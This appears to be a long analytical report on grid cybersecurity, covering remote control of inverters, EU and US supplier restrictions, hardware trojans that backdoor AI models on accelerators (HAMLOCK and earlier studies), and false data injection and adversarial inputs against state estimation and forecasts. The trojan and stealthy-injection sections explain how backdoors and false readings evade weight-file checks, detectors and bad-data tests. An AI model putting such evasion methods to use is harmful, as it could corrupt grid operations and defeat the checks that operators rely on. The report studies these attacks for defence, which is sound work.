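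Attackers can reach some devices directly over the internet, without breaking into a maker's cloud service. PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks* cites a Forescout count of about 35,000 exposed solar devices, 76% of them in Europe. The count includes monitors and data loggers as well as inverters. If each device controlled 10 kW, the total would be 350 MW, much less than a large maker's cloud service can reach.

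### The 2024 Deye shutdown

A manufacturer's software can stop inverters in customers' homes. In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere and displayed a message on their screens. According to heise's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that its contracts barred distributors from selling models in the United States that lacked American safety certification, and that the inverters regularly checked whether they were authorised. Deye said the warning appeared automatically when the check failed.

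Sol-Ark, which sells Deye-made inverters in the United States under its own brand, said it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered affected owners replacements at a reduced price. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* interprets Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet, and that only units without a connection would keep working. According to Utility Dive, Reuters' sources also said that someone had disabled the inverters from China.

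Deye and its critics disagree about whether a person's command or a built-in check stopped the inverters. The difference is fairly small for grid security, because in both cases the manufacturer decided the conditions under which other people's equipment would run. For an owner who didn't know about the check, it worked much like a backdoor. However, the accounts describe a dispute over sales territories, and none reports any effect on a grid.

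### How much capacity an attacker would need

Estimates range from a few dozen megawatts to several gigawatts, mostly because they are based on different grids and different definitions of a successful attack.

| Estimate | Power involved | Assumed grid | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts quoted by Reuters | 3–4 GW | Europe | Opinion, with no method given |
| Report by SolarPower Europe and the consultancy DNV | 3 GW | Europe | Simulations |
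| Centrii, 1,500 batteries | About 1.5 GW | Texas | Company's model |
| Centrii, 400 batteries | About 1.9 GW | Great Britain | Company's model |
| Centrii, 11–21 batteries | 22–42 MW | A regional grid | Extrapolation from an academic study |

The European figures are based on the fast reserves that operators in continental Europe hold to cover a sudden loss of 3 GW. A larger loss would exceed what they plan for, so 3 GW is a sensible warning level. Passing it does not automatically cause a blackout, since relays can still disconnect some customers first. The report described in PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* says only that an attack on 3 GW could have "significant implications".

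The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 GW of European solar capacity. Three gigawatts is 1.5% of that. But an attacker can only cut power that is flowing. When panels are producing a third of their maximum, a 3 GW loss requires 9 GW of inverters, and at night there is no solar output to cut.

The 2.2 GW lost in Spain's 2025 blackout is not a general threshold for grid collapse, because investigators attributed the blackout to oscillations, voltage control and protection. The parliamentary question therefore relies on a weak comparison when it sets Chinese makers' capacity against that loss and concludes that they could shut down Europe's grid. Experts cited in DW's *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (2026) consider a Europe-wide blackout unlikely, but think an attacker could disrupt particular regions.

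The battery estimates come from Centrii, a London security firm. Great Britain has about 1,400 large battery units with a total capacity of 6.8 GW, so 400 average units can supply about 1.9 GW. Centrii's chief executive, Rafael Narezzi, says Britain can absorb a sudden loss of at most 1.8 GW. The British estimate therefore seems to come from simple arithmetic on these figures.

The Texas estimate doesn't follow from the same calculation. Its 1,500 units of 1 MW each total 1.5 GW, which is less than the British limit, yet Help Net Security reports that the Texas limit is higher. The number makes more sense if each battery switches from full discharge to full charge. The grid then loses 1 MW of supply and gains 1 MW of demand per battery, so 1,500 units cause a 3 GW swing. But if the same applied in Britain, about half of Centrii's 400 units would be enough.

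The estimate of 11 to 21 batteries has a different origin. Centrii extrapolated it from a 2025 study by Afzal and colleagues, assuming batteries of 2 MW each. The study found that a load-altering attack using 15% of a battery fleet's power could push frequency outside its normal operating range. If Centrii applied the 15% directly, it assumed a region with only about 150 to 280 MW of batteries.

Losing 42 MW, the top of the range, would affect a small grid much more than a large one. By the frequency formula, frequency in the 50 Hz grid with 200 GW-seconds of stored energy would start to fall at about 0.005 Hz per second, which reserves would easily handle. In an isolated grid with 2 GW-seconds, it would start to fall at about 0.5 Hz per second, and customers could start losing power within two seconds.

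Most regions share the inertia of a much larger grid, so a result from a stand-alone test system is weak evidence of how many batteries would bring down a connected region. A small group of batteries could still overload a local line or upset the local voltage. The test-system estimate is also for pushing frequency outside its normal range, which operators would have to correct, while the Texas estimate is for what would supposedly cause a blackout affecting 30 million people. Centrii gives both numbers in the same document without reconciling them.

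Its forecast of a 92.1% chance of at least one major attack by 2031 deserves even less weight. That figure is the average of 10,000 simulation runs, which rely on assumed rates of compromise and an assumed 15% annual increase in attackers' capability. No attack of this kind has happened, so those assumptions can't be checked against real cases.

Narezzi argues that the risk depends on how many separate companies an attacker would have to break into to control more power than the grid can absorb, rather than on the number of batteries. A few optimisers and manufacturers' cloud services control most of the batteries, and some of these companies dispatch hundreds of megawatts. Operators could reduce the risk by limiting how much capacity any one login can move at once.

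Such an attack would also be hard to recognise. Batteries are paid to change their output in under a second, so a hostile change can look like normal operation. Narezzi suggests looking for batteries at several sites that push frequency further from normal when they should be correcting it, and that have only their control platform in common. The records of who sent which command usually belong to the optimiser or the manufacturer, and the grid operator may not be able to see them.

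### Europe's restriction on funding

The European Commission acted on the second worry, that a government might misuse a manufacturer's access. In December 2025 it named solar inverters as a high-risk dependency, and in April 2026 it adopted interim guidance that bars EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers. Officials named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern. Only China matters much in practice, because its companies supplied more than 80% of inverter shipments to Europe in 2025, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

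The guidance restricts EU funding for projects that use the equipment, but does not ban its sale or use. Pacheco (2026), in *EU moves to ban high-risk inverters from China over cybersecurity threats*, explains that the Commission passed no new law and relied on existing checks on individual projects and on the EU's financial regulation, which allows it to attach security conditions to funding. The restriction covers direct and indirect funding, including loans from the European Investment Bank. It also applies to the power converters in battery projects and, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU moves to restrict EU-backed financing for projects using high-risk inverters*, to suppliers that companies in high-risk countries ultimately own or control. A Chinese inverter would therefore still be covered if it were relabelled or made in a European subsidiary's factory.

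A Commission spokesperson gave the deadlines in pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). Projects already in preparation and connected to the EU grid could keep their suppliers if developers notified the Commission by 1 May and submitted the projects for decision before 1 November. Other grid-connected projects had to exclude high-risk suppliers immediately. For projects not connected to the EU grid, pv Europe gives a phase-out date of 15 April 2027, with exceptions for cases such as a delay of more than a year.

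Investors and the renewable energy industry asked for more time, but in late September the Commission kept the November date (Euronews, *EU Commission rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). The date has now passed. Projects that had already signed financing don't have to replace their inverters, although CMS warns that refinancing could bring them under the restriction.

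The EU is still negotiating a broader law, a proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions based on a foreign government's influence over a supplier, even where nobody has found a technical fault. PV Tech's *EU’s revised cybersecurity law targets ‘high risk’ suppliers* says it could also force operators to phase out equipment they have already installed. In September 2026, *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* reported on a draft that would target named suppliers instead of countries of origin. Officials would then have to make a case against each company, which is slower but fairer to suppliers that can show their controls are sound. Discussions on further restrictions were continuing in Brussels in late November.

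### Security against cost and supply

The direct cost of the restriction looks modest. The Commission says that inverters make up about 5% of the cost of a large solar installation. Abnett and colleagues report that EU-made inverters cost 20–40% more than Chinese ones, so using them would add 1–2% to the total. This fits the Commission's estimate of less than 2%. The percentage increase would be larger for households. Slides from the ESMC, whose members stand to gain from the restriction, cite a Wood Mackenzie estimate of 3–4% for ordinary home systems and up to 8% for some other designs.

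Forecasts of how much solar the restriction affects vary more. Abnett and colleagues calculated in June that it would affect at least 14 GW of new capacity, over 20% of a year's installations in the EU. Wood Mackenzie later estimated, in Energy Global, that it would affect just over 21 GW from 2027 to 2030, or about 5 GW a year. According to *EU restrictions on inverters could cut European solar deployment* (2026), the consultancy expects the restriction to reduce solar and storage installations over those years by 3% across the EU and by at least 5% in Central and Eastern Europe.

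Europe probably has enough inverter factories to meet demand. *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) analysis by Levi, Paoli and colleagues, puts European manufacturing capacity at 95 GW against demand of 90 GW. The margin is thin, and the IEA warns that the models these factories make don't always match the ones buyers need. The IEA also accepts the security concern, including the danger of malicious updates. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) gives a more optimistic estimate of about 100 GW of European capacity against 60 GW of demand, with perhaps another 100 GW available from countries such as the United States and India. Some of the European output already goes to other markets.

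Sufficient total capacity doesn't guarantee that a Czech installer can get a particular model next month and have it repaired locally. Chinese makers have built sales and service networks across Central and Eastern Europe that some European rivals lack. The director of the Czech Solar Association, whose members include Huawei, told Reuters that he expected installations to fall by at least two-thirds over the next one to three years. That is a much larger fall than Wood Mackenzie forecast for the region. A lasting fall of that size seems unlikely, but short delays are plausible.

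SolarPower Europe, the main industry association, objects largely to how the Commission acted. It complained that the Commission had published no written justification or scope, consulted nobody beforehand and made no impact assessment (Norman, 2026, *SolarPower Europe*). It also said the uncertainty was already delaying projects. The association has an interest in the matter, having readmitted Huawei as a member in 2025, but its complaint is reasonable. CMS confirms that the guidance had not been published in full, and the Commission based its assessment partly on classified evidence that outsiders can't examine.

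China's commerce ministry said it "refuses to accept" the restriction. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU rejected the suggestion that Beijing might use energy as a weapon, and asked the EU not to discriminate between suppliers. Sungrow said it complies strictly with EU rules and builds cybersecurity into its products.

The strongest security criticism of the restriction is that it doesn't cover existing equipment. If an attacker needs 3 GW and more than 200 GW of Chinese-made capacity is already online, slowing its growth won't make an attack impossible. pv magazine's *The real cybersecurity debate around Chinese inverters is only just beginning* (2026) adds that Western inverters may contain Chinese parts. The funding rule makes sense as a way to stop the dependence growing and to give other makers a market. For the next decade or so, controls on who can send commands to installed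 inverters would probably reduce the risk more than the rule would.

### National measures

Lithuania has blocked Chinese suppliers' remote access to control systems. Its energy minister also wants new European solar projects to use inverters made in the EU or the United States. Poland, where attackers struck wind and solar sites in December 2025, is assessing its options. A senior Polish energy official has said that a confirmed threat should lead to a total ban.

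The United States has gone further on new equipment. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-made inverters, whatever the maker's nationality, to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorisation they need for sale unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security approves them. The reasons the FCC quoted were dependence on foreign supply and possible misuse of remote connections by foreign firms or hackers. The quoted passages don't mention undocumented radios.

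Three weeks later a second notice from the FCC (2026) narrowed the rule to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid and have, or can accept, a wired or wireless communication part. This matches the risk more closely, since an off-grid inverter can't disturb a national grid. The notice also exempted products that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit.

The FCC still allows makers to send software and firmware updates that protect users of inverters it authorised before the rule. These updates can fix known flaws that any attacker could otherwise exploit, but allowing them also leaves makers that the US government distrusts with a way to change the software in inverters already on the grid.

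## Tampered chips that change an AI model's output

Tampering with the chip that runs an AI model can make the model give a utility wrong answers, even if the utility guards every login and checks every software update. Researchers have shown this in computer experiments and on one commercial accelerator design. No case outside research is publicly known.

### From weights to an answer

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function, such as turning negative totals into zero. It passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The intermediate values that pass between layers change with every input. The last layer's output may be a single number or a score for each possible category.

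An accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic quickly. It often has too little memory for a whole model, so software sends it the weights and inputs in pieces during the calculation.

Suppose a model with one neuron forecasts tomorrow's demand as 0.9 times today's, plus 20 MW for each degree below 15 °C. If today's demand is 1,000 MW and tomorrow will be 0 °C, the forecast is 900 + 300 = 1,200 MW. A tampered chip that replaces the weight of 20 with 2 gives 930 MW. The file on the utility's disk still contains the right weight, so checking it doesn't reveal the tampering, and the same file gives 1,200 MW on any computer with untampered chips. A chip could also change an intermediate value or the final answer without changing the weights.

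### The first attacks, 2018 to 2023

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes an attack that changes a network's intermediate values. It assumes a chip with one trained model built into its circuits, so a malicious manufacturer would know every weight. The attacker finds the neurons that most influence the answer and alters the circuits of a few of them. In computer experiments on seven-layer networks that read handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer made the network misread a chosen image as the digit the attacker wanted. Its answers to the ordinary test images stayed the same.

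A chip factory seldom knows which model an accelerator will run, because most accelerators run whatever model the customer loads, and the customer may not have trained it yet. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a hardware trojan that avoids this problem by staying inactive until someone loads replacement weights into it, after the chip is in use. The trojan then substitutes these for the target model's own weights as they stream into the accelerator, and leaves other models unchanged.

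The team built the trojan into a commercial accelerator design, Xilinx's Vitis AI, and tested it on a model that recognises traffic signs. Swapping 30 weights made the model classify stop signs as right-of-way signs whenever a certain pattern covered a sixteenth of the image. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Those 30 weights were 0.069% of the total, so the model had about 43,000 weights, tiny by current standards.

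This attacker needs access to the chip during design or manufacture, and later to the working device to copy the model and load the replacements. Warnecke and colleagues consider that realistic for nation-states and multinational corporations. But an intruder who gets that far into a utility's computers could often change the forecast directly. The trojan's advantage is that no check of the model file would reveal the change. The replacements fit only one particular model, so the attacker would probably have to prepare new ones after substantial retraining.

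### HAMLOCK

Scanning tools can sometimes find a backdoor in a model's weights, so *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker adjusts one to three neurons to give an unusually high value when a small square appears in a picture. The model alone still identifies the picture correctly, but one circuit added to the chip monitors those neurons, and another raises the score of the category the attacker wants. An accelerator maker could make both changes if a customer handed over a model to be prepared for the chip.

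The table gives results for four standard image collections. Where the team tried two network designs, the table shows the range of success rates and the largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures.

| Images | Success, one neuron | Success, three neurons | Largest accuracy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 100% | 97% | 1.0 points |
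| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 categories) | 100% | 94–96% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 100% | 93–97% | 2.8 points |

Without the tampered chip, the model put at most 0.6% of pictures containing the square in the attacker's category, which is why tests of the model alone miss the attack. Two tools for detecting suspicious pictures did no better than guessing, although they caught 81–100% of the pictures that triggered a conventional backdoor. Further training did not remove the altered neurons' function either. Amgain and colleagues write that the attack kept a 100% success rate after such training, but their table shows the rate falling as low as 89.5% for the three-neuron version.

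The hardware evidence is weaker. The team didn't manufacture a chip, so all its figures are estimates from chip-design software. The added circuits took up at most 0.1% of the accelerator's area and raised its power use by less than 0.05% in most cases, but by 3.4% in one compact design. The 0.01% in the paper's summary is the lowest overhead, not a typical one.

Amgain and colleagues call the trojan undetectable and argue that ordinary variation between chips would hide it, but they ran no hardware detection tests. "Hard to detect" would be fairer, because a trojan that makes up 0.01% to 0.1% of the design is at the edge of what testers can find, by the 2015 rule of thumb for power and timing measurements.

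### How far this carries to grids

All three studies used image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories. A demand forecast is a number, so a trojan would have to change it by enough to matter without making it look absurd. The experiments don't show how well that would work. The trigger is also harder to deliver than a sticker on a road sign, because it can reach a forecasting model only through its weather, meter or grid data. Amgain and colleagues suggest that the trigger could instead be a delay of months or certain weather, but they didn't test this on a forecast. Fault detection is closer to what the studies tested because it often sorts measurements into categories, such as "fault" and "no fault".

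Amgain and colleagues limit their claims to custom accelerators for small, low-power devices. They exclude commercial CPUs (the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers) and GPUs (the graphics processors that run most large AI models). Utilities seldom say which chips they use, so the hardware in this table is inferred from the size of each task and how quickly the answer is needed.

| Grid use | Likely hardware | Effect of a wrong answer |
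| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of demand and battery charge | Servers | Operators schedule too many or too few generators, with hours to correct it |
| Instructions to thousands of batteries | Cloud servers | Many devices charge or discharge at the wrong time |
| Inspection of drone pictures | Servers, or a small chip on the drone | Crews miss a tree or a damaged part |
| AI fault detection in a substation or on a line | Small dedicated chip or ordinary embedded processor | A fault persists, or a breaker opens needlessly if the detector controls it |
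| Conventional relays and inverter controllers | Small controllers without AI | Not applicable, though an ordinary hardware trojan could still affect them |

The uses that best match HAMLOCK affect the smallest part of the grid. One corrupted fault detector affects one line or substation, a loss that the grid should normally withstand under the N-1 rule. A batch of corrupted detectors would be more serious if their triggers activated together. The software that controls thousands of batteries could do much more damage, but it probably runs on a kind of chip that HAMLOCK does not cover.

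A trojan in a GPU is still possible, because a loadable trojan like the 2023 one can be built without knowing the model in advance. But a cloud provider may run many customers' models and move them between machines, so the attacker would have to find the right model on a tampered chip, which looks much harder than stealing the battery operator's password.

### Comparing answers from different chips

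A utility can look for this kind of tampering by running the same model, with the same inputs, on a chip from another maker. In the toy forecast, one chip would give 930 MW and the other about 1,200 MW. Two untampered chips may give slightly different results because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the utility has to allow for a small gap. A trojan that changes the output by less than that gap could go undetected, but it wouldn't change the forecast by much.

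HAMLOCK's results suggest that the comparison would work when the trigger is present. The attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on the tampered hardware and almost never on untampered hardware. When the trigger is absent, both chips give the same answer, so a test before installation could easily miss the trojan. Spot checks could also miss it. If a trojan alters one forecast and the utility rechecks one in a hundred at random, the utility has a 1% chance of catching the change.

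Rechecking every output is practical for ERCOT's forecasts, which update every hour, but harder for a fault detector that has to act within a tenth of a second. The detector's owner could install a second chip beside it, or save the inputs and replay them elsewhere after an incident, which might identify the cause but wouldn't prevent the damage.

Comparing outputs from two makers' chips wouldn't reveal attacks that produce the same wrong answer on both, such as a backdoor created by training alone, false input data, or a tampered circuit block that both makers bought from the same supplier. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a faulty chip or a different software version can also cause one. An engineer would need a third answer to tell which of the two is wrong.

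Averaging several models, as ERCOT does, would limit the harm from a tampered chip only if the models ran on separate hardware.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chip maker Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the company's H20 GPUs. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips. It published no technical evidence.

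Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post that August titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building such functions into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. No public proof supports the accusation, though Nvidia's denial doesn't rule it out. A Chinese grid company that runs forecasts on American GPUs has much the same worry as a European one that depends on Chinese inverters.

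People on both sides of the dispute mix up functions with very different consequences. To report its location, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. The chip only has to send a message, and its calculations don't change. A utility might object to revealing where its computers are, but its forecasts would not change.

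Remote disabling requires the chip to accept a command to stop. The utility would notice the shutdown almost immediately and could switch to other computers or an older forecasting method. Output tampering, as in HAMLOCK, requires changing the calculation, and the chip appears to work normally. The Chinese regulator's statement referred to tracking and shutdown, not to altered outputs. A badly designed tracking function could still give an intruder a way into the chip's software, which is a reason to test it before it becomes compulsory.

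### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced AI chips to China. The original text, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a chip security mechanism broadly enough to cover any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

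That version doesn't necessarily require a tracker in every chip. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters might be able to use on-site audits or legal attestations instead. The passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) require a way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, but contain nothing about switching it off. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler could have time to prepare. That criticism of the audits is fair, but it doesn't apply to automatic location checks.

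The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since moved toward tracking. At the end of November it said that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

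Congressional leaders decided to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing had already objected to that plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's measures. The act was not yet law on 8 December. Its March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement on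 exported chips.

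## False measurements and inputs that mislead grid software

A utility's chips and models can be sound and still give wrong answers if someone has altered their input data. Researchers have studied this problem longest in state estimation, the control room's calculation of voltages and power flows. More recent work covers forecasts, attack-detection software, and language models. Nearly all the grid evidence comes from simulations.

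### State estimation and the bad-data test

A control room collects more measurements than it strictly needs, so its software can check them against each other. The simplest model is

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's condition, and e is the list of meter errors. H is a matrix, a table of numbers that converts any condition of the grid into the readings it should produce. H depends on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties.

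In this linear model, the unknowns are voltage angles. The voltage rises and falls at the same rate everywhere, but at some buses it lags slightly behind others, and the angles measure this lag. Power flows toward the bus that lags, and a bigger lag means more power flows.

The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. A broken meter's readings usually conflict with those of nearby meters, which makes the residual large. If the residual exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

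### A false reading that passes the test

Suppose three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, and a power station at bus 1 supplies towns at buses 2 and 3. Let x₂ and x₃ be the voltage phase angles by which buses 2 and 3 lag bus 1, in units chosen so that a one-unit difference between two buses drives 1 MW through the line joining them. Line 1–2 then carries x₂ MW, line 1–3 carries x₃ MW, and line 2–3 carries x₃ − x₂ MW.

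Each line has one meter, with a typical error of 1 MW. With three meters and two unknowns, there is one check on the readings, which is that the flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 must add up to the flow on line 1–3. Untampered readings exceed the alarm threshold of 6.6 about 1% of the time.

| Readings | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Estimated flows | Sum of squared residuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
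| Honest | 51 | 80 | 32 | 50, 81, 31 | 3 |
| One altered | 51 | 90 | 32 | 53.3, 87.7, 34.3 | 16.3 (alarm) |
| Two altered together | 51 | 90 | 42 | 50, 91, 41 | 3 |

The unaltered readings have a mismatch of 3 MW, and the software attributes 1 MW of it to each meter. An attacker who adds 10 MW to one reading triggers the alarm. If the attacker adds 10 MW to two readings, the mismatch stays at 3 MW and the software accepts them. The town at bus 3 then appears to use 132 MW instead of 112 MW.

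The attacker's additions, (0, 10, 10), equal Hc, where c = (0, 10) is the error added to the two unknowns. Adding Hc to the readings moves the estimate from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009) that this works for any c. The residual doesn't change, so lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't catch the false readings without also rejecting the genuine ones.

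The harm depends on the direction of the error. If line 1–3 appears to carry more power than it does, operators might pay to reduce a flow that was already safe. If the attacker subtracts 10 MW from the two readings instead, operators might miss a real overload. The line's protection relay would still disconnect it if the current exceeded the relay's limit, because the relay measures the current itself and doesn't use the control room's estimate.

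### What the attacker must know and control

This attacker needs to know H and to alter several specific meters at once. In the 2009 simulations, inserting a chosen error into one unknown usually required altering only 10 specific meters out of the 1,122 in a 300-bus test system.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) were more cautious in a longer article with the same title. They pointed out that H changes often, as equipment fails or crews take it out for maintenance, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. An intruder who could get H from the control centre's computers might well find simpler ways to cause trouble there.

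Protected meters make the attack harder. Suppose the toy grid has a fourth meter that measures the total power delivered to bus 3, and the attacker can't alter it. It reads 112 MW, while the false line readings imply 132 MW. The sum of squared residuals rises from 3 to 136, far above the threshold of about 9 for four meters. One protected meter doesn't rule out every false vector, because some choices of c leave its reading unchanged. In this grid, two well-chosen protected meters would rule out all false vectors, because their readings alone would determine both unknowns.

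Nonlinear models also make false readings harder to hide. Modern control rooms typically use the full alternating-current (AC) equations, in which the effect of a change depends on the grid's present condition. False readings calculated from a fixed H therefore leave a mismatch that grows with the size of the falsification. An attacker who also has a good estimate of that condition can correct for the mismatch. Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, generated such readings for simulated AC grids of 14 and 118 buses, and the bad-data test flagged them no more often than genuine ones. Much of the research still uses simpler cases. Two of the three test systems in *GenAI-FDIA* (2026) are linear, and none has more than 30 buses.

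### Attacks learned from past data

An attacker who doesn't know H might learn the grid's regularities from old measurements. Islam, Kurban and colleagues tested this on a simulated 300-bus AC system in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026). Their attacker had no model of the grid or its detectors, but could read and alter 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of the sensors. Averaged over those four cases, 83% of the false samples passed the standard residual test and 84% got past machine-learning detectors. The false samples distorted the estimated distribution of demand by 22% on average.

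Those averages include a case in which the attacker controls every sensor, which strongly favors the attacker. With fewer sensors compromised, the untouched ones can reveal the false readings. If the chance of detection were 17% each hour and hours were independent, an attack would have about a one-in-three chance of lasting six hours without an alarm, and about a 1% chance of lasting a day. Consecutive hours probably resemble each other, which would improve the attacker's odds. The team measured the distortion in the estimate and didn't simulate a line overload or a blackout.

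Some learned attacks can be detected because their false readings fit together too well. Real meters are noisy, but a neural network trained to reproduce typical measurements tends to smooth out the noise. In the toy grid, three readings would agree almost perfectly hour after hour. The standard test misses this because it flags only large residuals.

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, added an alarm for unusually small residuals. On simulated 14-bus and 118-bus AC systems, this two-sided test caught up to 99% of three published attacks, while the standard test caught at most 5% with a similar false-alarm rate. The two-sided test needs no new equipment and no examples of attacks, so it looks easy to adopt. But the team didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it, and it has no particular advantage against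 the original Hc attack, which keeps the real meters' noise.

### Small changes to a forecast's inputs

Attackers can also give a forecasting model adversarial inputs, which are slightly altered to cause an error. In the one-neuron forecast described earlier, each degree below 15 °C adds 20 MW, so overstating a cold day's temperature by 2 °C lowers the forecast by 40 MW. A real model may use dozens of hourly temperatures, and an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up, whereas random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out.

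An attacker can learn which input changes will mislead a model by querying it with slightly different inputs, or by training a copy on similar data. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tried both methods on models of Swiss electricity demand. They changed only the temperatures, which forecasters often get from outside weather services. Changes of at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) raised the average error from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%.

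They then used the false forecasts to schedule generators in a simulation. Forecasts that were too high wasted money, and on some days the extra cost equalled that of four or five hours of normal operation. Forecasts that were too low left too few generators running, and the simulated grid had to cut off customers on 27% to 31% of days.

That last result reflects the simulation's design more than the Swiss grid. The simulation had seven generators and no power lines. It scheduled the generators a day ahead and couldn't start another one when demand turned out higher, whereas real operators notice the error in advance and can start fast hydro plants or import power. Its reserve requirement was 3% of forecast demand, at most about 285 MW over the normal range of demand, although one generator could produce 1,500 MW. An ordinary breakdown of that generator could therefore also have left customers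 without power. The forecast errors are good evidence that the forecasting models were fragile, but the blackout figures are a weak guide to what would happen on a real grid.

Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, studied a more delicate situation, in which a local network has little inertia and few reserves as it restarts after a blackout. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied factories that shift production to the hours with the lowest forecast price. All the effects in the table are simulated.

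| Study | Test system | Change to the inputs | Attacker's knowledge | Effect on operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Swiss demand, seven generators | Temperatures, by up to 4 °F | Type of model, plus past data or the ability to query it | Customers cut off on 27–31% of days |
| Chao and colleagues | 123-bus local network, split into four microgrids | Four to eight weather values in a 72-hour record | Ability to query the model | Restart plan fails in three of the four microgrids |
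| Kortmann and Cramer | Flexible factory, German power prices | Demand, wind and solar forecasts, by up to 0.1 standard deviations | Full access to the model | About 10% of the savings from flexibility lost |

In the restart study, changing four weather values left 81% of demand unserved in the worst-hit microgrid. The plan failed there because actual demand was 2,844 kW instead of the expected 2,822 kW, a difference of less than 1%. Chen and colleagues' models had larger percentage errors when predicting a whole country's demand, even without an attack, and demand in small areas is harder to predict. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast was otherwise accurate, but a restart plan with so little reserve could fail on an ordinary day. They recommend keeping more reserve, which would help against both attacks and forecasting errors. One microgrid had enough spare capacity and was not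 harmed.

### When a bigger error does less harm

Kortmann and Cramer compared an attack that made the price forecast as wrong as possible with one designed to invert the day's price pattern. The first produced forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost the factory more.

For example, suppose a factory can run for an hour either at night, when the true price is €40, or by day, when it is €80. If an attacker shifts the forecast to €90 at night and €130 by day, both prices are wrong by €50, but the factory still runs at night because night still looks cheaper. If the attacker instead shifts the forecast to €61 at night and €59 by day, each price is wrong by only €21, but the factory runs by day and pays twice as much.

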